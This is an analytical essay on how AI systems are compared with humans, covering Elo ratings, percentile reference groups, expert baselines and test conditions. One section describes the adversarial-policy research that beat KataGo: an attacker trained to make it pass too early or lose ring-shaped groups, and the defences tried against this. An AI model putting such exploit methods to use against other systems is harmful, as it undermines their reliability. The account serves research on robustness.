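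A record this lopsided also measures strength poorly. If the other 363 games were all wins, the formula would put the network 904 points above its average opponent. One more loss would lower that by about 70 points. Games against invited players with well-established ratings, including many near the network's own level, would reveal more about its strength than hundreds more wins against whoever turns up. The critics also wanted slower games, because people play better with more time and a network that doesn't search gains nothing from it.

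### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Opponents help decide which positions a player has to handle, and a player can be much weaker in unfamiliar ones. The smallest of the DeepMind chess networks was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change was too great for the network to handle. An opponent who could steer an ordinary game into equally unfamiliar positions would have a large advantage.

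Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to do this in Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Their target was KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. It learned by playing itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. More "visits" per move mean a larger search. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

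The attacking program began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position and used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies during search, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

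The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

They repeated the training against the protected version and got a different kind of attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The results against KataGo without the passing rule were:

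| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against the attacker, but at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

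This attacker loses to human amateurs. But in a pool containing only the attacker and KataGo at 4,096 visits, the formula would rate the attacker 623 points above KataGo, which beats professionals. The three form a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Earlier research had suggested that Go should become less circular as players get stronger, so Wang and colleagues had reason to expect few such circles at KataGo's level.

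People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help on the Go server KGS. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine handicap stones. With that head start, a professional would win practically every game against anyone.

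Go players had trained with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A rating from games against people in those years would have reflected opponents who didn't know how to exploit it. Once those people learned how, the program's rating against them could be far lower.

### Later defences, and a match in 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

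Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had included more than twice as much of this training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, nine times over. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Its play reached the level of top professionals when it used enough search. They then trained new attackers against each:

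| Program under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (a new, non-ring attack) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results against KataGo after nine rounds come from different attackers. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, so the extra training did make some attacks harder. The attacker that won 65 percent against the December 2023 version also did worse when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that it won 27 percent at 65,536 visits.

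Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. The defended programs still lost to new variations on the ring, which people find much alike and equally easy to handle. David Wu, who created KataGo, offers a reason in a comment on a forum version of *Beyond the Board*. Ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, and there are a vast number of ways to fight over one. The network gets too few examples to learn them all, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough.

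KataGo remains very hard to beat through normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a head start of two stones. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he lost the first and won the other two. The two stones were worth about 17 points of territory, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

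In the second game Shin chose an opening that left less room for KataGo to catch up, and he won by 4½ points. Judging by the match, KataGo's advantage over him was very roughly two stones under these conditions, but three games are too few to measure it precisely. Pelrine, an amateur, had given an earlier KataGo nine stones and still won, so no single rating for KataGo could predict both results.

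### OpenAI Five's public games

A high overall win rate can hide the same problem. OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it, partly to see whether creative opponents could find a reliable way to win. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Games that the human team abandoned counted as wins for the system.

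Twenty-nine teams beat the AI, and they won 42 games between them, so 13 of the wins came after a team's first. If every team had the same chance of winning each game, about 1 in 173, those 29 teams would have needed about 2,200 more games to get those 13 wins, which is nearly a third of all the games played by all 3,193 teams. Some of the winners must have been much more likely to win than the average team, either because they were better players or because they had found a strategy that worked.

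OpenAI Five's score of 99.4 percent puts it almost 900 points above its average opponent under the Elo formula. That gap is a fair summary of its results against the teams it faced, most of which had played it only a few times. With more time, a successful strategy against OpenAI Five could have spread to other teams, and the win rate would have fallen without any change to the system.

### Ratings with more than one number

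The most direct repair is to give each player extra numbers that describe its style. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, call this multidimensional Elo. In its simplest form, each player has a rating R and two further numbers, u and v. When player i meets player j, the usual rating difference is replaced by

R_i − R_j + (u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j)

The part in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, so a style advantage for one player is an equal disadvantage for the other.

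This solves the example with types X and Y. The system gets R = 2117, u = 1 and v = 0. Its opponents all get R = 2000 and u = 0, but v is 264 for type X and −264 for type Y. Against X, the difference is 117 + 264 = 381, which predicts a score of 90 percent. Against Y, it is 117 − 264 = −147, which predicts 30 percent. The difference between X and Y is 0, so they remain equal.

The model uses three numbers per player instead of one, and estimating them requires games against varied opponents. With few games, lucky results can look like effects of style. The model also can't predict results against a newcomer whose style hasn't been estimated, and ranking players by R alone again ignores how their results depend on the opponent.

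*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* applies a similar idea to language models. It describes each model by several skills and separates the chance of finishing a game properly from the chance of winning a finished game, which distinguishes forfeits for illegal moves from losses to better play. The framework drew on about 38,000 matches in 30 games, including some with human players.

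Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, keeps one number per player but changes which opponents count. Ordinary ratings are easy to distort by adding similar players. Take a pool with one player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and eight who always choose scissors. If everyone plays everyone once, with draws counting half, the results are:

| Player | Average score | Fitted rating relative to scissors | Score under Nash averaging |
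|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 89% | +342 | 50% |
| Scissors | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Paper | 11% | −342 | 50% |

The fitted ratings predict that rock would score 98 percent against paper, yet paper wins every time.

In Nash averaging, two imaginary managers each secretly pick a player from the pool to play against the other's pick. The method finds a random mix of picks that no rival can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium. Here each manager should pick rock a third of the time, paper a third and one of the eight scissors players a third. Each player's rating is its average result against that mix. Adding more scissors players doesn't change the ratings, because they all share the same third. If several mixes are equally good, the method uses the one that spreads its picks most evenly.

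*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a practical example of this effect among ten teams of programs that played simulated football. Team B had the highest Elo rating and team A the fifth highest, which implied that B should win 62 percent of its games against A. But A won or drew 59.7 percent of them, so B won only about 40 percent. Because A's figure includes draws, it doesn't prove that A was better than B, but it shows that the ratings badly overestimated B in this pairing. Nash averaging gave weight only to teams A, B and C, whose results against each other did not fit a single order.

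Nash averaging can discard the information people want from a rating. KataGo, the ring attacker and an amateur beat each other in a circle, so Nash averaging would rate all three equal, whatever the exact win rates. The tie correctly reflects that each player loses to one of the others, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether KataGo or the amateur would do better in an ordinary Go tournament.

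The method can give equally odd results when programs face tasks instead of opponents. One manager then picks programs and the other picks the tasks on which they do worst. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to Atari video games and found that human players tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that no program was yet better than people. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls the effect "adversarial task selection" and warns that the method may give weight to only some of the tasks. It favours voting instead, which ranks the programs on each task and combines the rankings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the example of 57 Atari games, each counted as one vote. Voting includes every task but ignores margins, so a narrow lead in a game counts as much as a huge one.

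Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play each other, uses different rating methods for different games. According to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), the chess leaderboard uses Elo. The leaderboard for Werewolf, in which a team of villagers tries to identify hidden werewolves through conversation, uses an "Equilibrium Rating". Judging by its name, this method belongs to the same family as Nash averaging. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on both leaderboards, but because the games differ, we can't tell from this whether the two methods would produce the same ranking from the same results.

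Equilibrium ratings are harder to calculate when a game has more than two sides or when one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. There may then be several equilibria that give different ratings, so the evaluator has to choose one. *Reevaluating Openended Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses risk-dominance, which roughly means preferring the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. Its ratings, like those from Nash averaging, don't change when someone adds near-copies of a model or a question.

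All of these methods use only existing results. Wang and colleagues had to train an opponent specifically to find KataGo's weakness. A more elaborate rating would not have revealed it, because no table of Go results could have included that opponent before it was trained.

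## Which people are in the comparison group

In summer 2025, a bot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551 entrants, in the top 7 percent, in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to anyone. With the same forecasts, it also ranked 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

A percentile is the share of a reference group that did worse, so it changes when the group does. Two later Cups followed the same pattern, the first with the Gemini bot again and the second with a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

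| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 (top 6.7%) | 37th of 51 (top 72.5%) |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 (top 4.3%) | 23rd of 42 (top 54.8%) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 (top 2.9%) | 33rd of 54 (top 61.1%) |

Between fall and spring, the result improved by one measure and got worse by the other. The number of entrants doubled, but the number of frequent forecasters rose by only 12, so nearly all the growth came from people who forecast on fewer questions.

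The bot's place is the same in both columns each time, so everyone who beat it was a frequent forecaster. This is probably because Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores. Someone who averages +20 on five questions gets 100 points, while a bot that averages +3 on fifty questions gets 150. The person may be the better forecaster and still finish lower. When a bot running on OpenAI's o1 came 25th of 617 in an earlier Cup, Metaculus warned in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* that it had not necessarily outperformed 95 percent of the participants.

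Frequent forecasters aren't necessarily the best. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters are harder to beat. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, nine of the ten who took part outscored every individual bot.

### Reweighting a result

If we know how a system does against each skill group, we can work out its result against any mix of them:

overall result = (share of group 1 × result against group 1) + (share of group 2 × result against group 2) + …

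In the summer Cup, 14 of the 51 frequent forecasters and all 500 occasional forecasters finished below the bot. The bot therefore beat 514 of the 551 forecasters, or 93 percent, and almost all of those it beat were occasional forecasters.

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot of 2024 shows how much the mix can matter. It played 29 people it had never faced before and won 13 of the matches, or 45 percent. DeepMind called this solidly amateur human-level performance. The robot won all 7 matches against beginners, 6 of 11 against intermediate players and none of 11 against stronger ones. With other opponents, the same robot would have had a very different win rate:

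| Opponents | Beginners | Intermediate | Advanced | Robot's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 29 in the study | 24% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Mostly beginners | 60% | 30% | 10% | 76% |
| Mostly advanced players | 10% | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The second row comes from 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.545 + 0.1 × 0. The robot's separate results against the three groups are more useful than any average of them, because a reader can weight them to match the opponents that matter for a given purpose.

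Reweighting can't make up for a small sample, however. Six wins in eleven matches are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent, and that uncertainty alone means the 76 percent figure could be anywhere from 67 to 85 percent. The method also assumes that the intermediate players in the study resemble intermediate players elsewhere, and it gives no estimate for groups the robot never played, such as professionals.

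Newer robots have played professionals. In April 2025 Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, won three of five matches against "elite" players and lost both its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Elite here meant more than ten years of active play and around 20 hours of training a week, as heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* explains. By December Ace could beat one professional out of two, Sony AI reported. An improved version then played eight more between February and April 2026. The results below come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026):

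| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women) | 5 (2017) | 31 | 100% |
| Kihara (women) | 13 (2022) | 26 | 100% |
| Shiomi (women) | 32 (2018) | none | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao (women) | 195 (2017) | none | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men) | 99 (2017) | none | 33% |
| Okano (men) | 179 (2026) | 193 | 100% |
| Igarashi (men) | 211 (2026) | 223 | 50% |
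| Ono (men) | 296 (2025) | 357 | 0% |

Sony AI concludes that Ace consistently outperforms professional players. This fairly describes its matches against the women, but Ace won more than half its matches against only one of the four men and averaged 46 percent across the four. Men and women have separate world rankings, so a place in one list can't be compared with the same place in the other. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano guessed that it could reach the top ten among women but would be around 50th among men. Ace's results against men ranked well below 50th suggest that her second guess was generous.

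The players described as "professional" also varied widely in standing. Three of the eight had no world ranking at the time, and several others had reached their best rankings years earlier. The matches against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano were internal tests without outside umpires. All eight were playing Ace for the first time, so the results don't show how Ace would do against opponents who had studied it.

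### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later work on this claim shows in unusual detail how a percentile depends on the comparison group.

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles for it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation of the 90th-percentile figure in OpenAI's documents. A footnote in a draft by the researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". The figure agrees with a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which was a similar test at the time.

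February is an unusual month to choose. Most people take the exam in July, and many of those who fail come back in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters do worse, too: in February 2023 they passed 35 percent of the time in Illinois, against 62 percent for people on their first attempt. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with other groups:

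| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July rows use Illinois score charts. For the other two rows, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores. He assumed a normal curve with a mean of 287.6, based on the published average for first-time takers, and worked out its spread from New York pass rates.

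The last step, from first-time takers to those who passed, is easy to follow. On this curve, 31 of every 100 first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, which means the 31 who failed and 31 of the 69 who passed. Thirty-one out of 69 is 45 percent. (Martínez's abstract gives about the 48th percentile, which is what the same calculation produces for a score of 300.)

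The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The re-analysis has real uncertainties, since it assumes a normal curve and pass marks differ between states. But the objection to treating February takers as "test takers" in general doesn't depend on that curve, because using the July chart alone lowers the percentile from about 90 to 68.

The score itself is less certain on the essays. Official graders receive training and a detailed guide for each question, and they practise on sample essays until their marks agree. The researchers who marked GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they compared its essays with good sample answers from Maryland that had no known scores. Prompting also made a large difference on the multiple-choice part. In Martínez's tests, a bare prompt put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of people who passed the exam, and a carefully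 prepared one put it at the 82nd.

Each row of the table is useful for a different question. Someone deciding whether GPT-4 writes legal essays as well as new lawyers do would want the 15th percentile, if the essay score is right. Someone asking whether it would pass doesn't need a percentile, only the fact that 298 is above 270.

### What counts as an expert

Many developers now compare their models with experts, which narrows the comparison group without fully defining it. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions by David Rein and colleagues, is a well-known example. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, and other people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that these experts got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after allowing for errors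 found afterwards. Skilled non-experts got 34 percent, even though they could search the web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

The non-experts were specialists in other fields, so a test developer could describe either group as "people with advanced scientific training". Each question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25 percent. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, the experts knew about 53 percent of the answers and the non-experts about 12 percent. A group drawn equally from both would score about 50 percent, and readers couldn't tell why from its members' credentials.

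Most reported scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues kept questions that both experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. The subset therefore separates the two groups well, but the original experts' answers aren't a fair baseline for it, because applying the rule strictly guarantees them a score of 100 percent.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that PhD experts score 65 percent on the Diamond questions, and lists a top model score of 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The 65 percent comes from the full GPQA set, so the 31-point gap is between a model's score on Diamond and people's score on the full set.

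OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70 percent, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*. If all experts knew the same answers and guessed the rest, a 65 percent score on the full set would imply that new experts would score about 96 percent on questions that two experts had already got right. If one expert's success on a question were unrelated to another's, the expected score would be 65 percent. These estimates leave out the effect of removing questions that non-experts found easy, but a result so close to the lower one suggests that experts differ a great deal in which questions they can answer. OpenAI's experts may also have been a poorer match for the questions or tried less hard.

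In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 77.3 percent on its first answers and became the first model to beat the company's experts. It scored 92.8 percent in physics but 64.7 percent in chemistry, so beating the experts overall doesn't show that it beat the chemists at chemistry. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

Current models score well above experts on these questions whichever expert figure we use, so the exact baseline no longer decides the comparison. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a best score of 95.45 percent as of September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

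The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, matches experts to questions more closely. It covers practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. Each virologist received questions from their own specialism and could use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of them on the questions each had answered.

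The experts scored low largely because of the marking. Each question presents several statements, and a person must pick out all the true ones to get any credit. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 74 percent of the time would get all five right only 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). o3's score of 43.8 percent would correspond to about 85 percent accuracy per statement. It would therefore have made about three mistakes for every five the experts made, even though its score was double theirs.

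A baseline also has to match the questions the model received. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, a language model, on only 107 of the 279 questions in its version of the test, because the others need images. The report compares Beam with the experts' score on the same text-only questions, 21.1 percent, and places it among the highest-scoring models. Using only these questions changed the baseline slightly, but the size of the change could not be known without calculating it.

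### Volunteers, exclusions and small samples

Even participants with the right credentials and specialty may not be typical of their field. Suppose half the specialists in a field would score 70 percent on a test and the other half 50 percent, for an average of 60. If the stronger half are twice as likely to volunteer, they make up two thirds of the sample and the baseline rises to 63. The baseline could also be too low, because the best specialists may be too busy to take part. The professionals who played Ace were volunteers, and a player with a reputation to protect might well have declined. Without information on the people who refused, we can't tell whether such a sample is stronger or weaker than the field as a whole.

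Removing people after the test has a more predictable effect. If a group's scores are normally distributed with an average of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, dropping the lowest fifth raises the average to about 65. A model that scored 62 percent then goes from above the human average to below it. Martínez did this openly in the last comparison by leaving out everyone who had failed.

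Excluding people can be reasonable. For example, the score of someone who clicked through a test without reading it is weak evidence about human ability. The safest rule is set in advance and based on something other than the score, such as whether people followed a simple instruction hidden among the questions. Choosing people by their results on an earlier test is also legitimate, as with the superforecasters in ForecastBench, as long as the baseline is labeled as theirs and not as that of people in general. Choosing them by their results on the same test is worse, because it selects for good luck as well as skill.

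Many human baselines rest on very few people. *TasteVal* had 24, Metaculus used ten Pros, and Ace's record against professional men is based on four players. A model that outscores all ten experts in a study may not beat practically every expert, because a model that outscores only 74 percent of experts would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. Giving those ten people more questions would measure each of them better but would not make them more representative.

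### A checklist, and what it costs

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues drew on research about measurement to write recommendations for human baselines, along with a checklist for reporting them. They then used the checklist to review 115 baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that baselines in general were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims about differences between people and AI, including the common claim of "super-human" performance.

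Their recommendations cover each stage of a study. Researchers should first define the population they want to compare the system with, then choose how to sample it and recruit enough people to detect a difference of the size that matters. They should give people and models the same test items and check for differences in instructions, layout and effort that could affect the scores. The analysis should use the same measure for both groups and state the uncertainty in each result. The report should give enough detail for others to judge or repeat the work. Defining the population first would have prevented the confusion over GPT-4's percentile, because researchers would have had to specify who the "test takers" were.

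McCaslin and colleagues have similar requirements in their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. If the human figure is not an average and uses a different measure from the model's, the report should explain why. Developers may omit a human baseline if they explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details were missing from at least one report, and a few were missing from all of them.

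The main objection to better baselines is the time and money they take. For GPQA, three non-experts tried each question. At half an hour per attempt, 448 questions come to 672 hours of work, not counting the experts' time. Specialists are expensive and scarce, and a company that releases several models a year may not want to wait for them. A rule that only allowed large, carefully sampled baselines would probably lead many developers to publish none.

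The objection applies much less to the reporting part of the checklist. A developer who has already tested ten people knows who they were, how it found them and whether it dropped anyone, and can write that down in an afternoon. Developers can also reuse an expensive baseline for later models, as they have with GPQA, if the questions and conditions stay the same.

Some of the cost also depends on how the study is designed. Suppose a developer can afford 500 answers from experts who average 65 percent and whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points. If five experts answer 100 questions each, the average is uncertain by about 14 points either way. If 50 experts answer ten questions each, it is uncertain by about 6, because the result depends less on which experts happened to take part. Finding 50 experts takes more effort than finding five, but each expert spends far less time.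 Ten questions are too few to measure any one person well, so this design suits a comparison with the average expert. To estimate what percentage of experts a model outperforms, the developer needs many people and many answers from each, which remains expensive.

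## How fatigue, time limits, tools and pay change human scores

A test records how people performed on one occasion, which may be well below what they can do. A doctor might diagnose 60 percent of difficult cases correctly when rested and free to look things up, but only 40 percent from memory at the end of a long shift. An AI system that scores 50 percent would do worse than the doctor in the first case and better in the second. Choosing the right experts for a baseline doesn't prevent this, because their scores still depend on the conditions they work under.

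### Fatigue

Long stretches of demanding thought cause mental fatigue, which tends to lower accuracy and slow reactions, according to *Prolonged theoretical classes impact students' perceptions*. The effect can be very small in ordinary testing sessions. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) analysed about two million national tests from Danish schools. Class timetables and computer availability determined when each child took a test, so good pupils could not pick the best hours. Average scores fell by 0.9 percent of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7 percent of a standard deviation.

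On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, starting six hours later would lower a pupil's score by about 0.8 points, and a break would raise it by about a quarter of a point. The later start would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 48th. Differences between human groups, such as the gap between GPQA's experts and non-experts, are many times larger.

Long exams don't always lower scores. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* compared students' scores on the first and second halves of three 100-question university exams, which took them an average of 125 minutes. On two of the exams, they did equally well on both halves. On the third, their average rose from 74 percent in the first half to 79 percent in the second. The later questions may have been easier, so this doesn't show that people improve as they tire, but a large fatigue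 effect would probably have been noticeable.

Both studies cover students who were at most a few hours into a normal day's work. Long chess games test endurance more, but late mistakes in them are difficult to interpret because the players are often short of time as well as tired. A cleaner experiment would give the same experts comparable tasks when rested and when tired, in random order.

### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

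AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, invites some of the world's best competitive programmers to its annual finals in Tokyo. In July 2025 it let an OpenAI system compete with them. Contestants had ten hours to write a program that guided robots across a grid with as few commands as possible. The problem has too many possible solutions for anyone to find the best one, so contestants keep improving the one they have.

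Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won a 10-hour coding contest with about 1.81 trillion points to the OpenAI system's 1.65 trillion, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). No other person beat the system. Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) reports that Dębiak said afterwards he was completely exhausted and had slept about ten hours in three days.

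The result shows that a very tired person could beat this system on this problem. Nobody knows what he would have scored after a few good nights' sleep, so we can't tell how much fatigue affected his score. If sleep would have added a tenth to it, his lead would have been about 20 percent instead of 9.5. If adrenaline was making up for his tiredness, sleep might have added nothing. His win also isn't evidence that fatigue does little harm, because a contestant whose work had suffered badly from lack of sleep would probably not have finished first among the human finalists.

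Even the size of his lead is uncertain, since it was 5.5 percent in the provisional results and 9.5 percent in the official ones. Dębiak told reporters that he could easily imagine a different problem on which AI would beat people by a wide margin. In his own analysis of the contest, he also warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single event, according to 홍 (2026) in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*.

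The 2026 final gave people more chance to rest. It ran over two days, and the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) closed submissions from ten at night until eight in the morning, although that alone wouldn't stop anyone from working. The organisers also picked a problem meant to suit people. This time OpenAI's system "completely demolished human competitors", Dębiak said, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

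The next day the system won the algorithm division, a seven-hour contest on problems with exact solutions. It scored 8,300 points, and the best person scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

Comparing the two years can't isolate the effect of rest, because the AI system, the problem and the contest length also changed. The system had clearly become much stronger. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said it could not have solved most of the algorithm problems six months earlier.

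### Time limits

In 2025, OpenAI's system led for most of the ten hours and Dębiak overtook it near the end. If the organisers had stopped the contest a few hours early, the system would probably have won. But the result might have been different if everyone had known in advance that the contest would be shorter, because people plan around the limit. Dębiak moved most of the robots as a single group along a fixed route and concentrated on where to place walls, because he thought ten hours was too short to build a design with several groups and separate routes.

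RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that the evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts under different time limits. Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025). Given 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. In METR's paper, people were already narrowly ahead at eight hours.

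The agents scored higher at first, but people overtook them when given more time. The agents could write and test code within minutes, so they improved quickly and then ran out of ideas that worked. People spent much of the first two hours understanding the task, but what they learned kept raising their scores later. A study that used only a two-hour limit would have correctly reported that AI was far ahead at that limit, and one that used only a 32-hour limit would have correctly reported the opposite.

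The ratios need some care because RE-Bench gives 0 to the starting code and 1 to a strong reference solution. If people have barely improved the starting code after two hours, even a modest score for the agents is several times higher. Scores of 0.05 and 0.20 have the same ratio as 0.20 and 0.80, but the second gap is four times as large. Each person worked for up to eight hours, so the human result at 32 hours is the best of four separate attempts. It doesn't show how well one expert would do after four days on the task, with more time to learn and to get tired.

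The agents of 2024 are out of date, but newer agents can show the same pattern over longer periods. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents improve as they use more computing power. Its Elo scale treats the same system at different computing budgets as different players. The paper compares this improvement with the simple alternative of starting afresh each time and keeping the best attempt.

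Suppose one side makes n such attempts and the other makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with probability n / (n + m). The Elo formula turns this into a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n / m)

points. Twice as many attempts are worth 120 points and ten times as many are worth 400, whatever the task, as long as ties are negligible. An agent that learns from its earlier work should do better than this. Across 14 problems, several agents did at first, but by the largest budgets all four agent systems were gaining less than 400 points for each tenfold increase.

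On one AtCoder problem from a contest that lasted many days, the two agents' progress levelled off within a day, while the top ten human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook them. Liu and colleagues ran the agents for at most 72 hours, so any later comparison depends on extrapolating the agents' curves. They also measured time by the clock, including hours when people slept, so counting only hours of work would make the people overtake the agents sooner.

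OpenAI's win in 2026 is consistent with this. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed how uncertain that was. A better system can delay the point at which people overtake it from hours to days, and if it keeps finding improvements, they may never overtake it. In the algorithm division, the system had solved three problems after two hours, when no person had solved more than one, and it was still ahead after seven hours.

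The ranking of AI systems can also change as they spend more time on a task. *Infrathon* (2026) tested how well agents speed up the software that runs AI models. After a quarter of the allowed time, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 with a mean rank score of 84.0 to 79.2. At the halfway point Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and it stayed ahead.

An agent's score also depends on how it divides its time. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests engineering work, half-length runs scored 9.7 points lower than full-length ones, and taking the better of two recovered only 4 of those points. On a packing puzzle, however, Liu and colleagues found that three medium-length sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. Reporting only that people and AI had "the same total time" leaves out whether either side could start again and keep its best result.

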